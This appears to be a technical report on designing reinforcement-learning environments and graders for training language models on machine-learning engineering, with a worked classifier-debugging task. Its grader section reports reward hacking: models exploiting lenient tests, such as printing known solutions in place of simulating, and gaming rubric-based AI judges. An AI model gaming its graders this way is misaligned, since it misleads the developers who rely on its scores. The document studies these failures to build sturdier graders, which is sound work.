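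The filter is crude. A model that solves a task 5% of the time will fail all four attempts 81% of the time, so many of the tasks "never solved" were probably hard but solvable, and larger groups of attempts could have included a success to learn from. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes training with a fixed group size for this reason, and proposes making more attempts at harder problems. Some of the apparent shortage of tasks is therefore a shortage of computing power, which complicates Preference Model's claim that compute is not the bottleneck.

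### Why a stock of tasks wears out

Successful training raises pass rates, so it moves tasks towards the end of the table where they stop being useful. *DAPO* reports that the share of problems the model solved every time grew throughout training. Du and colleagues chose their coding tasks carefully, but with one of the three coding tools they tested, the share of groups with no signal grew from 44.7% on the first pass through the pool to 51.4% on the third and last, because more tasks became too easy than came within reach. With another tool, the share stayed at about 43%.

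Tasks with no spread of scores also make updates less reliable. If half of a batch of 256 tasks has no spread, the update depends on only 128 tasks, so chance influences it more. *DAPO* drops these tasks and draws more until the batch is full. Adding this step to a system that already had several other improvements raised its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. But the step requires extra attempts and uses up the useful tasks faster.

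Adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't help if the model already gets full marks on them. In an example from *EnvOpt* (2026), a model got full marks on every recorded attempt in a simulated audio-delivery service. An AI agent then generated new tasks without changing the difficulty, and the model got full marks on those too.

Tasks have to get harder as the model gets better. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, a company that trains openly available models, defines a task's difficulty relative to the model being trained. Reflection gathered several million tasks and cut them to just under a million. The final training run made more than 100 million attempts, or roughly a hundred per task. When the run was 83% complete, Reflection introduced a harder set of software tasks. The model's score on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, rose from 35% shortly before the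 change to 41% at the end of the run, though some of that gain may have come from more training.

Reflection also found free public environments valuable early on, but had to filter them heavily once its model was strong. Whether environments are scarce therefore depends on the model being trained. A collection that no longer improves a leading company's model may keep improving a smaller one for months. A task that is useless today because no model can solve it may be ideal next year.

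Some environments can produce harder tasks on demand. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had a language model write puzzle environments with an adjustable difficulty level. In one, the solver must find the path with the lowest total across a grid of numbers, and a higher level means a larger grid. They discarded environments where the setting didn't clearly affect the pass rate, often because the puzzles were trivial or impossible at every level. RLVE, another set of generated environments, adjusts the difficulty automatically as the model improves. An ML task could have similar settings, such as the number of planted bugs or the time allowed. But a larger grid requires much the same skill as a small one, so a difficulty setting is a poor substitute for new kinds of tasks.

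Developers can also get more out of tasks the model has mastered. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) takes one of the model's rare failed attempts, cuts it off partway, and has the model continue from there. It chooses a point from which the model recovers about half the time, because the training signal is strongest there. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) instead constructs failed attempts to compare with the successes. In a preliminary experiment, 443 more problems became too easy by the 80th training step, while the model's accuracy on AIME rose from 22% to 33%. Both methods reduce the need for new tasks, but they come from work on reasoning problems, where restarting halfway requires only the text so far. Restarting halfway through an ML project would also require a saved copy of its files and running programs.

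Permanently retiring a task also carries some risk, because models can lose skills. In one of the runs by Du and colleagues, the pass rate rose on 1,135 tasks and fell on 471. Each pass rate is based on only eight attempts, so many of the falls may be due to chance, but occasionally retesting retired tasks would take little compute.

### Learning from a single good solution

Supervised fine-tuning does not need a spread of scores. The developer gives the model a worked solution, and the algorithm makes every token of it more probable. *DeepSeekMath* puts supervised fine-tuning and GRPO into one formula, in which the weight on each token is always 1 for supervised fine-tuning and depends on the advantage for GRPO. One good solution is enough for supervised fine-tuning, even if the model has never solved the task itself. Barber and Denain note that this makes it more practical where good solutions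 are easy to produce but a reliable grader, or enough variation between attempts, is hard to get.

Developers commonly use supervised training first, so that the model can complete some tasks before reinforcement learning starts. Reflection began with a short supervised stage, using successful attempts by an earlier version of its model. Senghaas and colleagues trained a small model on 884 examples of web research before starting reinforcement learning on the same kind of task. The order matters because a model with a pass rate of 0.1% learns almost nothing from GRPO, while the same model at 5% can learn quickly.

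A task with a pass rate of zero is therefore useless for GRPO, but a model may still learn from it through supervised training on a solution. This weakens the argument about scarce environments, although less for ML engineering than for most work, because someone has to produce the solution, and an expert may need several days for one ML project. A stronger model can produce it more cheaply, but a company with the strongest model has no stronger one to copy from. A founder told Barber and Denain that companies behind the frontier are more interested in supervised training. Their access to stronger models may be one reason, though the founder's explanation was that large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to set up.

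Copying also has limits, because a polished solution seldom includes the mistakes that the model tends to make, or how to recover from them. GRPO trains the model on its own attempts, including its mistakes, and can reinforce an approach that no demonstrator thought of.

### One score for hours of work

A model asked to improve an image classifier might write a sound training program, accidentally let test images into the training data, train for three hours, and then write a careful report. The grader finds the leak and returns 0. GRPO gives every token in the attempt the same negative advantage, so the sound program and the careful report become less probable along with the mistake. In a successful attempt, GRPO rewards the wasted steps as much as the decisive one. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame is called the credit-assignment problem. *FIPO* (2026) identifies GRPO's uniform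 treatment of tokens as a basic difference from PPO, which can give each token its own value.

Averaging over many attempts solves part of the problem. If attempts that check the data for leaks succeed more often than those that don't, checking will become more likely overall, even though the algorithm never singles it out. But suppose half of all attempts include a check that raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%, a large effect for one step. The difference would reach twice its standard error, the usual threshold for telling an effect from chance, only after about 100 attempts. Training does not need that much certainty about a single step, and the same check will be useful in other tasks, so evidence can build up across them, which is another reason to want many varied tasks.

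Longer tasks make each attempt less informative and more expensive. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, observes that a single reward at the end becomes sparser and noisier per step as the work gets longer. In the coding runs by Du and colleagues, an attempt took about 15 minutes on average. At a pass rate of 2%, a model needs an average of 50 attempts per success, or about 13 hours of running time. If each attempt takes four hours, a success takes 200 hours, and an ML task may occupy expensive chips for much of that time.

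One remedy is to score the steps as well as the result. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO in which a second model scores each step of a solution, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from the steps that follow. This works only if something can judge unfinished work. In ML engineering, some intermediate results are easy to check, such as whether a data split is clean or a program runs, but the value of an early design decision may be unclear until the end. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit-assignment methods, reports that researchers have tested these methods on attempts of 5 to 30 turns, where a turn is one action by the model and the response to it. It warns that for much longer attempts, estimates for each turn require a lot of compute and become unreliable.

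Still, a single final score has worked better than this might suggest. Du and colleagues graded their model's attempts only as a pass or a fail at the end, with no reward for rereading files. Yet with one coding tool, the share of attempts in which the model reread a file after editing it rose from 73.6% to 98.1%. By the end of that run, an average attempt had 83 turns, well beyond the range in the survey. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 64.0% to a peak of 70.4%.

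Those attempts were still short by the standards of ML engineering. In Reflection's run, half the attempts finished within about 12 minutes and only about 2% took longer than an hour, though a few lasted more than six hours. Reflection also set a time limit for each task and discarded attempts that exceeded it. Such limits keep chips from sitting idle, but they can bias training towards quick approaches even when a long experiment would work better. Some researchers address this by adjusting updates for how long an action takes. Published results therefore support learning from one final score after minutes of work, and sometimes an hour or more, but much less is known about projects that take a day.

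## What an environment must contain to resemble real machine-learning work

A task can be the right difficulty for training and still be poor practice for the job if it leaves out what makes the job hard. Public environments for ML engineering leave out much of that difficulty. Many come from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. A competition starts with clean data, a stated goal and an agreed measure of success, while an engineer in a company may need weeks to get that far.

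### Kaggle competitions and research problems

In *MLE-Dojo*, Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) turned more than 200 Kaggle competitions into tasks for language models, with 150 for training and 50 for testing. They chose competitions that many people had completed, and left out beginners' exercises and very hard competitions. The tasks cover tables, images, text and time series. Each comes with a description, a dataset already split into training and test sets, a program that computes the competition's metric, and a copy of the human leaderboard.

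A model has five basic actions. It can request the task description, check a piece of code for errors, run code in full and submit the resulting predictions, look back at its history, or start over. In the published tests it had 15 steps, up to 12 hours, and 32 GB of memory on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip on which engineers train most models. Its score is the share of human competitors it beats,

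s = 1 − p/N

where p is its rank and N the number of entries, so 300th place out of 1,000 scores 0.7.

These tasks cover part of real machine-learning work. *MLE-bench* (2024), an earlier benchmark that supplied 68 of the competitions, lists preparing large datasets, managing long training scripts and debugging models that perform badly. It also acknowledges that real AI research, unlike Kaggle, may have no clear problem statement, and that choosing the data and metric is part of the problem. Models may also have been trained on published solutions to old competitions.

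MLE-Dojo also lacks inherited code. The model writes a solution from scratch, usually as a single program, while most engineers take over a working project and change one part of it. Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on MLE-Dojo, make this criticism in *BuggyMLE*. A subtler difference is the feedback. A model in MLE-Dojo can submit predictions as often as its step limit allows and gets a score each time, whereas an engineer may wait weeks to learn how a new model performs with real users.

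RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, has only seven environments, each a research-engineering problem. METR compared models with 61 human experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each, or about 80 hours of expert time per environment. In one problem, the model being tested runs small training experiments to predict how well a model trained with much more compute would perform.

Even these problems are tidier than real work. METR combined them with other tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which lists how the set differs from real jobs. Real tasks rarely have automatic scoring, and they often involve other people or AI agents, limited resources, conditions that change during the work, and serious consequences for mistakes. METR also rated its tasks on 16 factors that make work "messy". Tasks from RE-Bench and from HCAST, METR's set of software tasks,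 had an average of 3.2 factors, and none had more than eight.

MLE-Dojo is easier to expand than RE-Bench because Kaggle supplies data, a metric and thousands of human results for every new competition, while each new RE-Bench problem needs its own design and its own experts. Neither puts the model into a project that is already under way.

### What ordinary coding tasks leave out

Suppose a company uses a small language model to sort customer messages into categories. After a change to the data pipeline (the code that turns raw records into training data), the classifier's accuracy falls by five points. An engineer has one GPU and four hours to find the cause and fix it. The fix may be one line of code, but several things make it hard to find.

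Machine-learning experiments are slow. The tests in an ordinary coding task finish in seconds, but *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one run of the code on standard ML tasks takes nearly 200 seconds on average, and training the company's classifier might take 50 minutes. The engineer therefore has to ration experiments by trying an idea on a tenth of the data, stopping a run that is going badly, or reading old logs before starting a new run. A model will learn these habits only if its time limit is too short to test everything, and it must be able to see how much time it has left. The 12-hour limit in MLE-Dojo would rarely matter, because at 200 seconds a run, a model could use all 15 of its steps and spend less than an hour running code.

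Results are also noisy. Training starts from random numbers and usually reads the data in random order, so the same code gives a slightly different accuracy each time. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 0.4 points. A loss of five points would stand out after one run, but a loss of half a point would not. To tell it from chance at the usual threshold of two standard errors, the engineer would need n runs with the change and n without, where

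2 × 0.4 × √(2/n) ≤ 0.5

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is six, which means 12 runs and ten hours of training. Trying many ideas makes the problem worse, because if the engineer tests ten changes that have no effect, the best of them will on average look about 0.6 points better than the original.

AI agents often mistake luck for progress. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' claims with the logged results of 119 runs on 12 tasks in training language models, designing chips and speeding up a training program. Only 16–29% of the claimed improvements were real. An environment that fixes the random numbers in advance, as programmers often do to make tests repeatable, gives a model no practice at avoiding this mistake. A better environment leaves the randomness in and supplies logs from several runs of the unchanged code, so that the model can estimate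 the noise without using its GPU.

### Bugs that raise no error

A training program with a serious fault can run to the end and produce a model that is merely worse, whereas a fault in ordinary software often causes a crash or a failed test. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes SilentTrain Bench, a set of tasks that involve repairing such training faults. In one task, the program skips one batch during a pass through the training data. In another, it reports a total loss (the error that training tries to reduce) that leaves out one component. *TTrace* (2025) found that when a faulty program trains a model on many GPUs at once, even the curves that engineers watch for trouble can look much like those of a healthy run.

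Wu and colleagues developed a way to plant faults like these in large numbers. A language model explores a working ML project and inserts a plausible mistake anywhere from data loading to evaluation. A script then runs the whole project. It keeps the mistake only if the project crashes or its result worsens by more than three standard deviations of its normal variation, or by at least 10% where nobody has measured that variation. Another procedure then applies each edit on its own to the clean project to separate real faults from harmless edits, which stay in as decoys. The team made 6,674 faulty versions from 222 projects.

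Some of these faults lower the accuracy measured when the model tests its work on validation data, which is set aside for that purpose. Others are *silent* and affect only the final predictions on held-out data. In one case, a numbering mistake in the labels left the validation score at 0.953 while the test score fell to 0.017. Every model the team examined fixed silent faults much less often than visible ones. Realistic faults were also harder to fix than crude ones, because many were defensible choices that suited the data badly. A domain expert reviewed 30 of the planted faults and judged 27 plausible in working ML code.

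### Unclear requests and untidy projects

Colleagues seldom write complete instructions. They ask for "the usual baseline" or "the current config", and the project may contain three files that fit. Calendar Gym, a simulated office calendar built by the company Turing, gives some idea of how much this matters. According to Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026), agents granted a colleague access to the right calendar 89% of the time when the request gave the calendar's exact identifier, but only 41% when it described the calendar in ordinary words. Their errors included taking the first match without checking it and inventing a calendar that did not exist.

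Turing's two percentages come from a single scenario, and Turing sells environments, so the exact size of the drop deserves little weight. Looking up a calendar is also far simpler than working out what a colleague means by a baseline. But the same mechanism readily applies to ML engineering, where a model that picks the wrong one of three configuration files can waste an hour of training before anything looks wrong.

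For *ARE-bench*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) recruited researchers who had worked with AI agents on their own research projects, and took 75 requests from the middle of those projects. They restored the files as they were at the time of each request, without tidying them. The average task had 41 files, and the projects included outdated drafts, misleading file names and paused runs. The model also received a summary of the earlier decisions that still applied, covering about ten previous requests on average.

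When Lin and colleagues checked only the requested output and general good practice, three models passed in about 69% of attempts. When they also checked the same work against earlier decisions and the requirements in the project's files, the models passed in 28% to 40%. Some decline was inevitable, because an attempt passes only if it meets every item on the checklist, and the second checklist was longer. But the gap between two of the models grew from less than half a percentage point to almost 12 points, so the extra checks measured something the shorter list had missed. In one task, two attempts both got a broken training program running again, but one also changed parts of the method that the project was supposed to reproduce.

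Vague instructions are useful for training only if the model can work out what they mean. Lin and colleagues kept an unstated requirement only when a competent researcher could have inferred it at that point in the project. Without such a rule, a task rewards lucky guesses about what its author wanted. An environment with vague instructions therefore needs to include the missing information in its files or provide a simulated colleague who can answer questions.

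### Deciding what to try

When a problem has several plausible causes and there is time for only a few experiments, the engineer's main decision is which cause to test. An environment can reproduce this decision by including more plausible causes than the model has the budget to test, and evidence that makes some more likely than others. A task with one obvious cause measures only whether the model can fix the problem.

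Some causes also hide each other. If two faults both spoil the labels, fixing one may hardly change the accuracy, and an impatient engineer will undo the fix. Agents made a similar mistake in *Bench the Weights* (2026), a set of 42 problems in which they repair a neural network by editing its weights directly. Most agents found the fault, and most failures came later, when an agent reversed a correct edit because the score had not changed yet. An environment with interacting faults would give models practice at keeping a well-supported explanation.

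In an undated advert for engineers to build environments about kernels, Preference Model wrote that a strong environment covers a niche or very hard area where benchmarks show that models lag. The company also wanted each environment to use real features of the hardware, such as splitting a calculation into blocks that fit in a chip's fast memory, and to run on unusual chips or simulators of them. Each needed a recognised reference to measure against, such as cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of matrix routines, and a design that could produce many diverse tasks.

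Realism in this case comes from the hardware. A kernel that is fast on one chip can be slow on another with less memory, and general programming skill doesn't replace knowledge of the chip. The criteria don't cover vague requests, inherited code or misleading evidence. That is reasonable for kernels, where the goal is usually clear and a timer can measure progress, but an environment could meet every criterion and still give a model no practice at the classifier problem.

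### The classifier task in full

The classifier problem can become a task with all of these features. The model receives this request: "The message classifier has been worse since last week's data refresh. Can you find out why and get it back to where it was?" It has a command line, one GPU, four hours and the following material.

| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| `build_dataset.py` | Code that matches each message with its label and divides the data for training and validation |
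| Data | 240,000 messages and 252,000 labels, because annotators later corrected 12,000 of them |
| Pipeline tests | Checks on column names and row counts, all of which pass |
| `train.py` | The training program, with three configuration files, only one of them in use |
| Run logs | Five training runs from before the refresh and one from after it, with the number of messages in each category |
| Weekly reports | Accuracy on 2,000 new messages that staff label by hand and the model cannot open |
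| Change history | 14 changes from the week of the refresh, four of them to data or training code |
| A colleague's notebook | One experiment, with the conclusion that a software upgrade caused the drop |

The planted fault is in `build_dataset.py`. The old code sorted the labels for each message from oldest to newest and kept the last one, so corrections replaced the original labels. Somebody reversed the sort during a rewrite, but the code still keeps the last label. As a result, all 12,000 corrected messages, one in twenty, have their original labels again. Most of them are refund disputes that annotators had moved from "billing" to "refunds".

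The fault raises no error and is silent in Wu and colleagues' sense. The same code prepares the training and validation data, so the classifier is both trained and tested on the old labels, and its validation accuracy stays near 92%. Only the weekly report, which uses fresh labels, shows a fall from 92% to 87%. A model that retrains the classifier and checks the validation score may well miss the fault.

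The other three changes to the code are distractors. One upgrades the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and has no effect on accuracy. Another changes how the learning rate, the size of each training step, falls during training. This lowers accuracy by about half a point, a real loss but one hidden by noise and far too small to explain the drop. The third adds messages from a country where the company has just started business, which could innocently explain any shift between categories. The colleague blamed the tokenizer after a single run with the old version scored 0.6 points higher, a difference that chance could easily produce. Whoever builds the task should test each distractor alone on the clean project, as Wu and colleagues do, to make sure that it is harmless or minor.

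Starting with the logs is better than the obvious plan of reversing the four changes one at a time and retraining after each, which would take 200 of the 240 minutes and produce validation scores that don't reveal the cause. The logs show that the number of "refunds" messages has dropped sharply since the refresh, and a new country would be unlikely to remove old refund disputes from the data. Comparing a few of those messages with their labels points to the sort order as the cause. The repair takes a minute and retraining takes 50, which leaves time to check the result.

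"Where it was" is also vague. The weekly reports give 92% before the refresh, while an old project description gives 94%, measured on a dataset the company has since replaced. The model can work this out from the dates. Scoring the repair automatically is a separate and difficult problem, because the most convenient number in the project is misleading.

The classifier task could still be too easy for the strongest models. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 fully repaired 21 of 22 projects that contained a single fault, but only two of 22 when the projects were twice as large and had between 23 and 60 faults each. Adding faults reliably makes a task harder, but real projects rarely acquire 50 faults in a week. The classifier task instead relies on misleading evidence for its difficulty. A developer would have to run the current model on it many times to learn whether its pass rate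 is in a useful range.

### What counts as diversity

A developer who has built the classifier task can produce a thousand versions in an afternoon by changing the company, the file names and the categories, but these would add little diversity. Two tasks are near-copies if the same procedure solves both with only the names and numbers changed. Tasks that are not near-copies differ in the skill they require, the setting in which the model works, or the cause of the failure.

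| Change to the classifier task | What is new |
|---|---|
| New company, file names and random numbers | Nothing |
| The same sorting fault in an image project, inside a company's own framework | Setting |
| The same project, but the weekly report uses an outdated list of categories | Cause |
| The same project, with a request to halve training time without losing accuracy | Skill |
| No fault at all, because customers have begun to write about a new product | Cause, and the skill of recognising that no repair is needed |

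Each combination of skill, setting and cause is a *kind* of task. A simple count of kinds would exaggerate diversity if most tasks belonged to one of them, so a better measure is the effective number of kinds,

D = 1 / Σ q_k²

where q_k is the share of tasks that belong to kind k. Ecologists use the same formula for the variety of species in a habitat. A thousand tasks spread evenly over 50 kinds have a D of 50. If 951 of the tasks are near-copies and each of the other 49 kinds appears once, D is about 1.1. The formula treats all kinds as equally different, which they are not, but it does show how little a thousand renamed tasks add.

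*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) uses the term *task scaling* for adding tasks to an environment that stays the same. The survey *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025) argues for more emphasis on varied environments, partly because agents may learn more from simple tasks in complex environments than from complex tasks in simple ones. It also warns that each additional environment tends to help less than the one before.

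In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 14 billion weights on mathematics, coding, web and app tasks to measure how much different types of new data help. They defined error as the negative logarithm of the success rate on held-out tasks. The part of this error that more data can remove shrinks roughly as D^−α, where D is the number of distinct items of one type and a larger α means faster improvement. The exponent α was 0.07 for new content in the same surroundings, such as another issue in the same software project; 0.28 for new structure, such as different tools or test output; and 0.44 for new worlds, such as a project or app that the model had never seen. Doubling the number of items therefore removes about 5%, 18% and 26% of the reducible error respectively.

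The experiments did not include ML engineering, and He, Chen and colleagues claim only that the order of the exponents is reliable, not their exact values. They also found that adding tasks had almost no benefit when there were few environments. This limits what Preference Model can gain from designs that each produce many tasks. A matrix-multiplication environment with a hundred matrix sizes produces nearly identical tasks. One that covers several chips and types of calculation produces more kinds of task, but neither provides an unfamiliar codebase.

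### Realism against the number of attempts

A realistic task uses a lot of computing time. Zhou and colleagues express the running time for each training example as proportional to

N × T × c

where N is the number of attempts, T the maximum number of steps in each, and c the time that one run of the code takes. With eight attempts, 15 steps and 200 seconds a run, the code runs for almost seven hours in total. Eight attempts at the classifier task can occupy a GPU for 32 hours, and the 64 attempts that a hard task may need can occupy it for 256.

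To shorten runs, Zhou and colleagues had language models invent new ML tasks, each with its own hidden rule linking the data to the right answers, and limited the datasets to 50 to 200 examples. An average run then took less than 15 seconds, which cuts the seven hours to half an hour. They built the tasks from scratch because shrinking an existing competition changes its test data and makes comparison with the human leaderboard meaningless.

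Small datasets preserve some features of real work better than others. A vague request or a misleading notebook takes no extra compute, so a small task can include either. But if every experiment takes 15 seconds, a model can try four changes in a minute and has no reason to think about which to test. The developer can restore some of the need to choose by allowing only three training runs, however short. A task that fits on one chip cannot include faults that appear only when many GPUs work together.

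Measurements get noisier as datasets shrink. With 2,000 hand-labelled messages in each weekly report, the fall from 92% to 87% is about five times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With 200 messages, the same fall is only about 1.6 times its standard error, and a sensible engineer might wait another week before looking for a fault. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing projects that ran fast and gave stable results, but this left out much of the slowness and noise that engineers have to deal with.

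Developers could also run the likely experiments in advance and return the stored result when the model starts one of them. In the classifier task, most 50-minute training runs would then return a result immediately, while a simulated clock still deducted 50 minutes from the budget. If the model tries an experiment the developers didn't anticipate, the program has to actually run the training.

The results from He, Chen and colleagues suggest that a fixed amount of computing time is better used on new worlds than on extra attempts at familiar tasks, which had an exponent of only about 0.11. Tasks with a very low pass rate are an exception, because a small group of attempts may contain no success to learn from. A developer might therefore use small, fast versions for most of the training and keep the four-hour versions for a model that already solves the small ones fairly often. Zhou and colleagues'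 models improved on full-size Kaggle competitions after practising on tiny datasets, but competitions have clean data and clear goals, so this is weak evidence that small tasks can teach a model to find a fault like the one in the classifier.

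## Reward functions that measure the work and resist gaming

An attempt at the classifier task produces a changed project and a retrained classifier, which a grader has to turn into a numerical score. A robust grader avoids both *false passes*, which are high scores for work the model didn't do, and *false fails*, which are low scores for valid solutions the task's author didn't foresee.

People who build environments worry most about false passes. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality, and one founder told them that achieving it takes "many many iterations". Audits differ on which error is more common. *Veritas* (2026) used an AI agent to look for faults in the graders of published benchmarks. Of the 158 faults that survived a further check, 91 made the grader too lenient and 29 made it too strict. In *From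 Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which covers tasks where coding agents revive old software, 24 of 28 faults made the grader reject valid work and two made it accept bad work. The difference may come partly from how the audits searched, because an auditor that writes solutions to fool a grader will mostly find loopholes.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) summarises research on the different kinds of damage these errors do. In a simple theoretical model, training still teaches the right behaviour despite random grading mistakes, as long as the grader passes good work more often than bad. Systematic false passes can stall training or make it collapse, because every attempt that uses the same loophole earns an undeserved reward. False fails waste good attempts and lower the measured pass rate, so a developer may discard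 a useful task, believing that no model can solve it.

### Graders for machine-learning work

The most natural grader for ML engineering is a held-out metric, such as a classifier's accuracy on data that the language model could not see during its attempt. Raw metrics are hard to compare across tasks, since two points of accuracy may be trivial on one dataset and a record on another. A scaled score solves this:

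score = (result − starting score) / (reference score − starting score)

The score is the result's improvement over the untouched project divided by the reference solution's improvement, so the untouched project scores 0 and matching the reference scores 1. If a classifier starts at 87% and the reference reaches 92%, a result of 90% scores 0.6. The formula also works for error rates and running times, where lower is better, because the numerator and denominator both change sign. METR's RE-Bench scales its results this way.

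Scaling magnifies noise when the reference is barely better than the start. If the start is 91.5% and the reference is 92%, a lucky gain of 0.4 percentage points adds 0.8 to the score. The developer also has to decide whether to cap scores at 1. A cap removes the incentive to beat the task author's reference, but without one, a single absurdly high score from a bug or a hack can dominate a group of attempts.

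For kernels and other code that has to run fast, graders combine correctness with speed. *MusaCoder* (2026), which describes training a model to write kernels, gives a bonus for speed only after the code has compiled and produced correct answers, and treats implausible speed-ups as failures. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a kernel benchmark, estimates the shortest time the chip could possibly need, T_min, from the amount of arithmetic and data movement. With T_b for the time of a baseline program and T_k for the new kernel's time, its score is

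S = (T_b − T_min) / ((T_k − T_min) + (T_b − T_min))

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the physical limit scores 1. If the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 50, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67. A measured time below the limit means that either the estimate of the limit is wrong or the kernel exploits a flaw in the test.

Automated tests check only specific behaviours. One task in the software-revival suite required a program that simulates fluid flow, but its grader gave full marks to a 134-line program that evaluated the exact solutions printed in the task's specification instead of simulating anything. The three strongest models wrote real solvers anyway, but in training the grader would have rewarded the shortcut just as much.

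Tests can also be too strict, especially if a language model writes them. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined 16 model-written graders that rejected valid solutions. Some forbade changes to files that the instructions allowed the solver to change. For eight of the 16, the model had tried its grader only on solutions that the faulty check allowed, so the fault never showed. Adding more tests doesn't always help. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes an audit of 2,821 programs that a weak set of tests had passed and a stricter set had rejected. Only about 48% were wrong, and the rest failed for other reasons, such as mistakes in the extra tests or limits on computing resources.

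A model in training can also fool a language model that marks its work against a rubric, a written list of criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong model as the judge, and had three frontier models check the results. Among criteria that the weak judge had only just begun to mark as met, the share that all three checkers rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They passed answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, gave credit for points that the answer only implied, or accepted a mention of the right topic in place of the precise claim.

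Using a better judge doesn't fix a bad rubric. Even after training with the strong judge, models grading by the rubric ranked the trained model's answers above the original model's, while models judging overall quality ranked them below. The trained model's answers had become more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but less accurate and concise, which it mostly didn't penalize. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. This makes a rubric harder to exploit but can't supply missing criteria.

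### Luck in the measurements

An accuracy measured on n test items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy. With 2,000 items and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points.

Suppose 64 attempts all produce classifiers with a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors are independent, the highest measured accuracy will on average be about 2.3 standard errors above the mean, so the best attempt will seem to reach 82%. Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse. A training algorithm that compares the attempts will then strongly reinforce whatever the luckiest one did.

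Real classifiers' errors are correlated, because the classifiers are tested on the same items and tend to fail on the same hard ones. If two equally good classifiers disagree on a share q of the items, with one right and the other wrong, luck can separate their scores only on those items. The relevant standard error then falls to √(q/2n).

| Test items | Luck of the best of 64, independent errors | Luck of the best of 64, classifiers disagree on 4% of items |
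|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.6 points | 2.3 points |
| 2,000 | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |
| 20,000 | 0.7 points | 0.2 points |

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured this effect in their own program, which searches automatically for a good model and had wrongly used the test data to pick its winner. The bias was at most 0.27 points, about a fifth of what a standard formula for independent errors predicts. The program also checked its 60-second time limit only between experiments, so it typically ran for 120 seconds. With both flaws corrected, the share of datasets on which it beat two established rivals fell from 59% to 34%, and most of the fall came from removing the extra computing time. An environment that gives a model four hours therefore needs to enforce the limit from outside.

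A larger test set is the most dependable way to reduce the effect of luck on scores. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better. The final score overstated true accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

Adding test items doesn't remove the noise from training, which has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points in the classifier example. Averaging four runs with different *seeds*, the values that set a run's random numbers, halves this to 0.2 points but takes four times as much computation.

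A threshold that rewards only gains larger than luck would explain needs no extra compute. But the threshold rules Hu and Tang tried did no better over whole runs than keeping the best score. Their case may have been especially difficult, since most of the changes proposed after the first rewrite were harmful. A threshold can still stop a grader from rewarding meaningless differences.

A second hidden test set, not used in the reward, shows whether gains on the first are real. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) used two hidden sets for an agent that enters Kaggle competitions, one to guide the agent's search and the other to choose its final entry. The agent saw the labels of neither. Its average standing against human competitors was 13.0 percentile points higher after 24 hours, and 18.4 points higher after 72, than when it measured its own progress. Choosing the final entry with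 the first set worked almost as well, so nearly all of the gain came from having one fixed test outside the agent's control. The second set is therefore more useful for checking results than for improving them.

### Grading the classifier task

Because the fault also affects the project's validation data, a grader needs fresh messages with correct labels. Staff label 2,000 by hand each week, so five weeks of labeling gives a hidden set of 10,000 messages and a standard error of just under 0.3 percentage points. If the starting score is 87% and the reference score is 92%, plausible attempts might score as follows.

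| What the language model did | Validation accuracy | Accuracy on fresh messages | Scaled score | Label check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92% | 87% | 0 | Fail |
| Undid the learning-rate change | 92.5% | 87.5% | 0.1 | Fail |
| Trained a larger classifier on the faulty labels | 94% | 89% | 0.4 | Fail |
| Repaired the sort order | 91.5% | 91.5% | 0.9 | Pass |
| Repaired the sort order and undid the learning-rate change | 92% | 92% | 1 | Pass |

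A grader based on validation accuracy would give its highest score to the larger classifier and its lowest to the correct repair. The scaled score ranks the attempts correctly but still gives 0.4 to one that left the fault in place.

The label check closes that gap. It sends a few hundred hidden messages with corrected labels through the project's data pipeline and confirms that the newest label comes out. It accepts any valid repair because it tests the pipeline's output. The model could restore the old sort order, keep the first label instead of the last, or replace the script, and a check for one particular line of code would reject two of those three repairs.

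Luck in training and testing together can shift accuracy by about 0.5 points, or 0.1 on the scaled score, so the difference between 0.9 and 1 in any single attempt is mostly noise. The simplest solution is to give 1 to any attempt that passes the label check and reaches 90% accuracy on fresh messages, and 0 to everything else. This removes the extra reward for noticing the learning-rate change, which is too small to measure reliably in one run.

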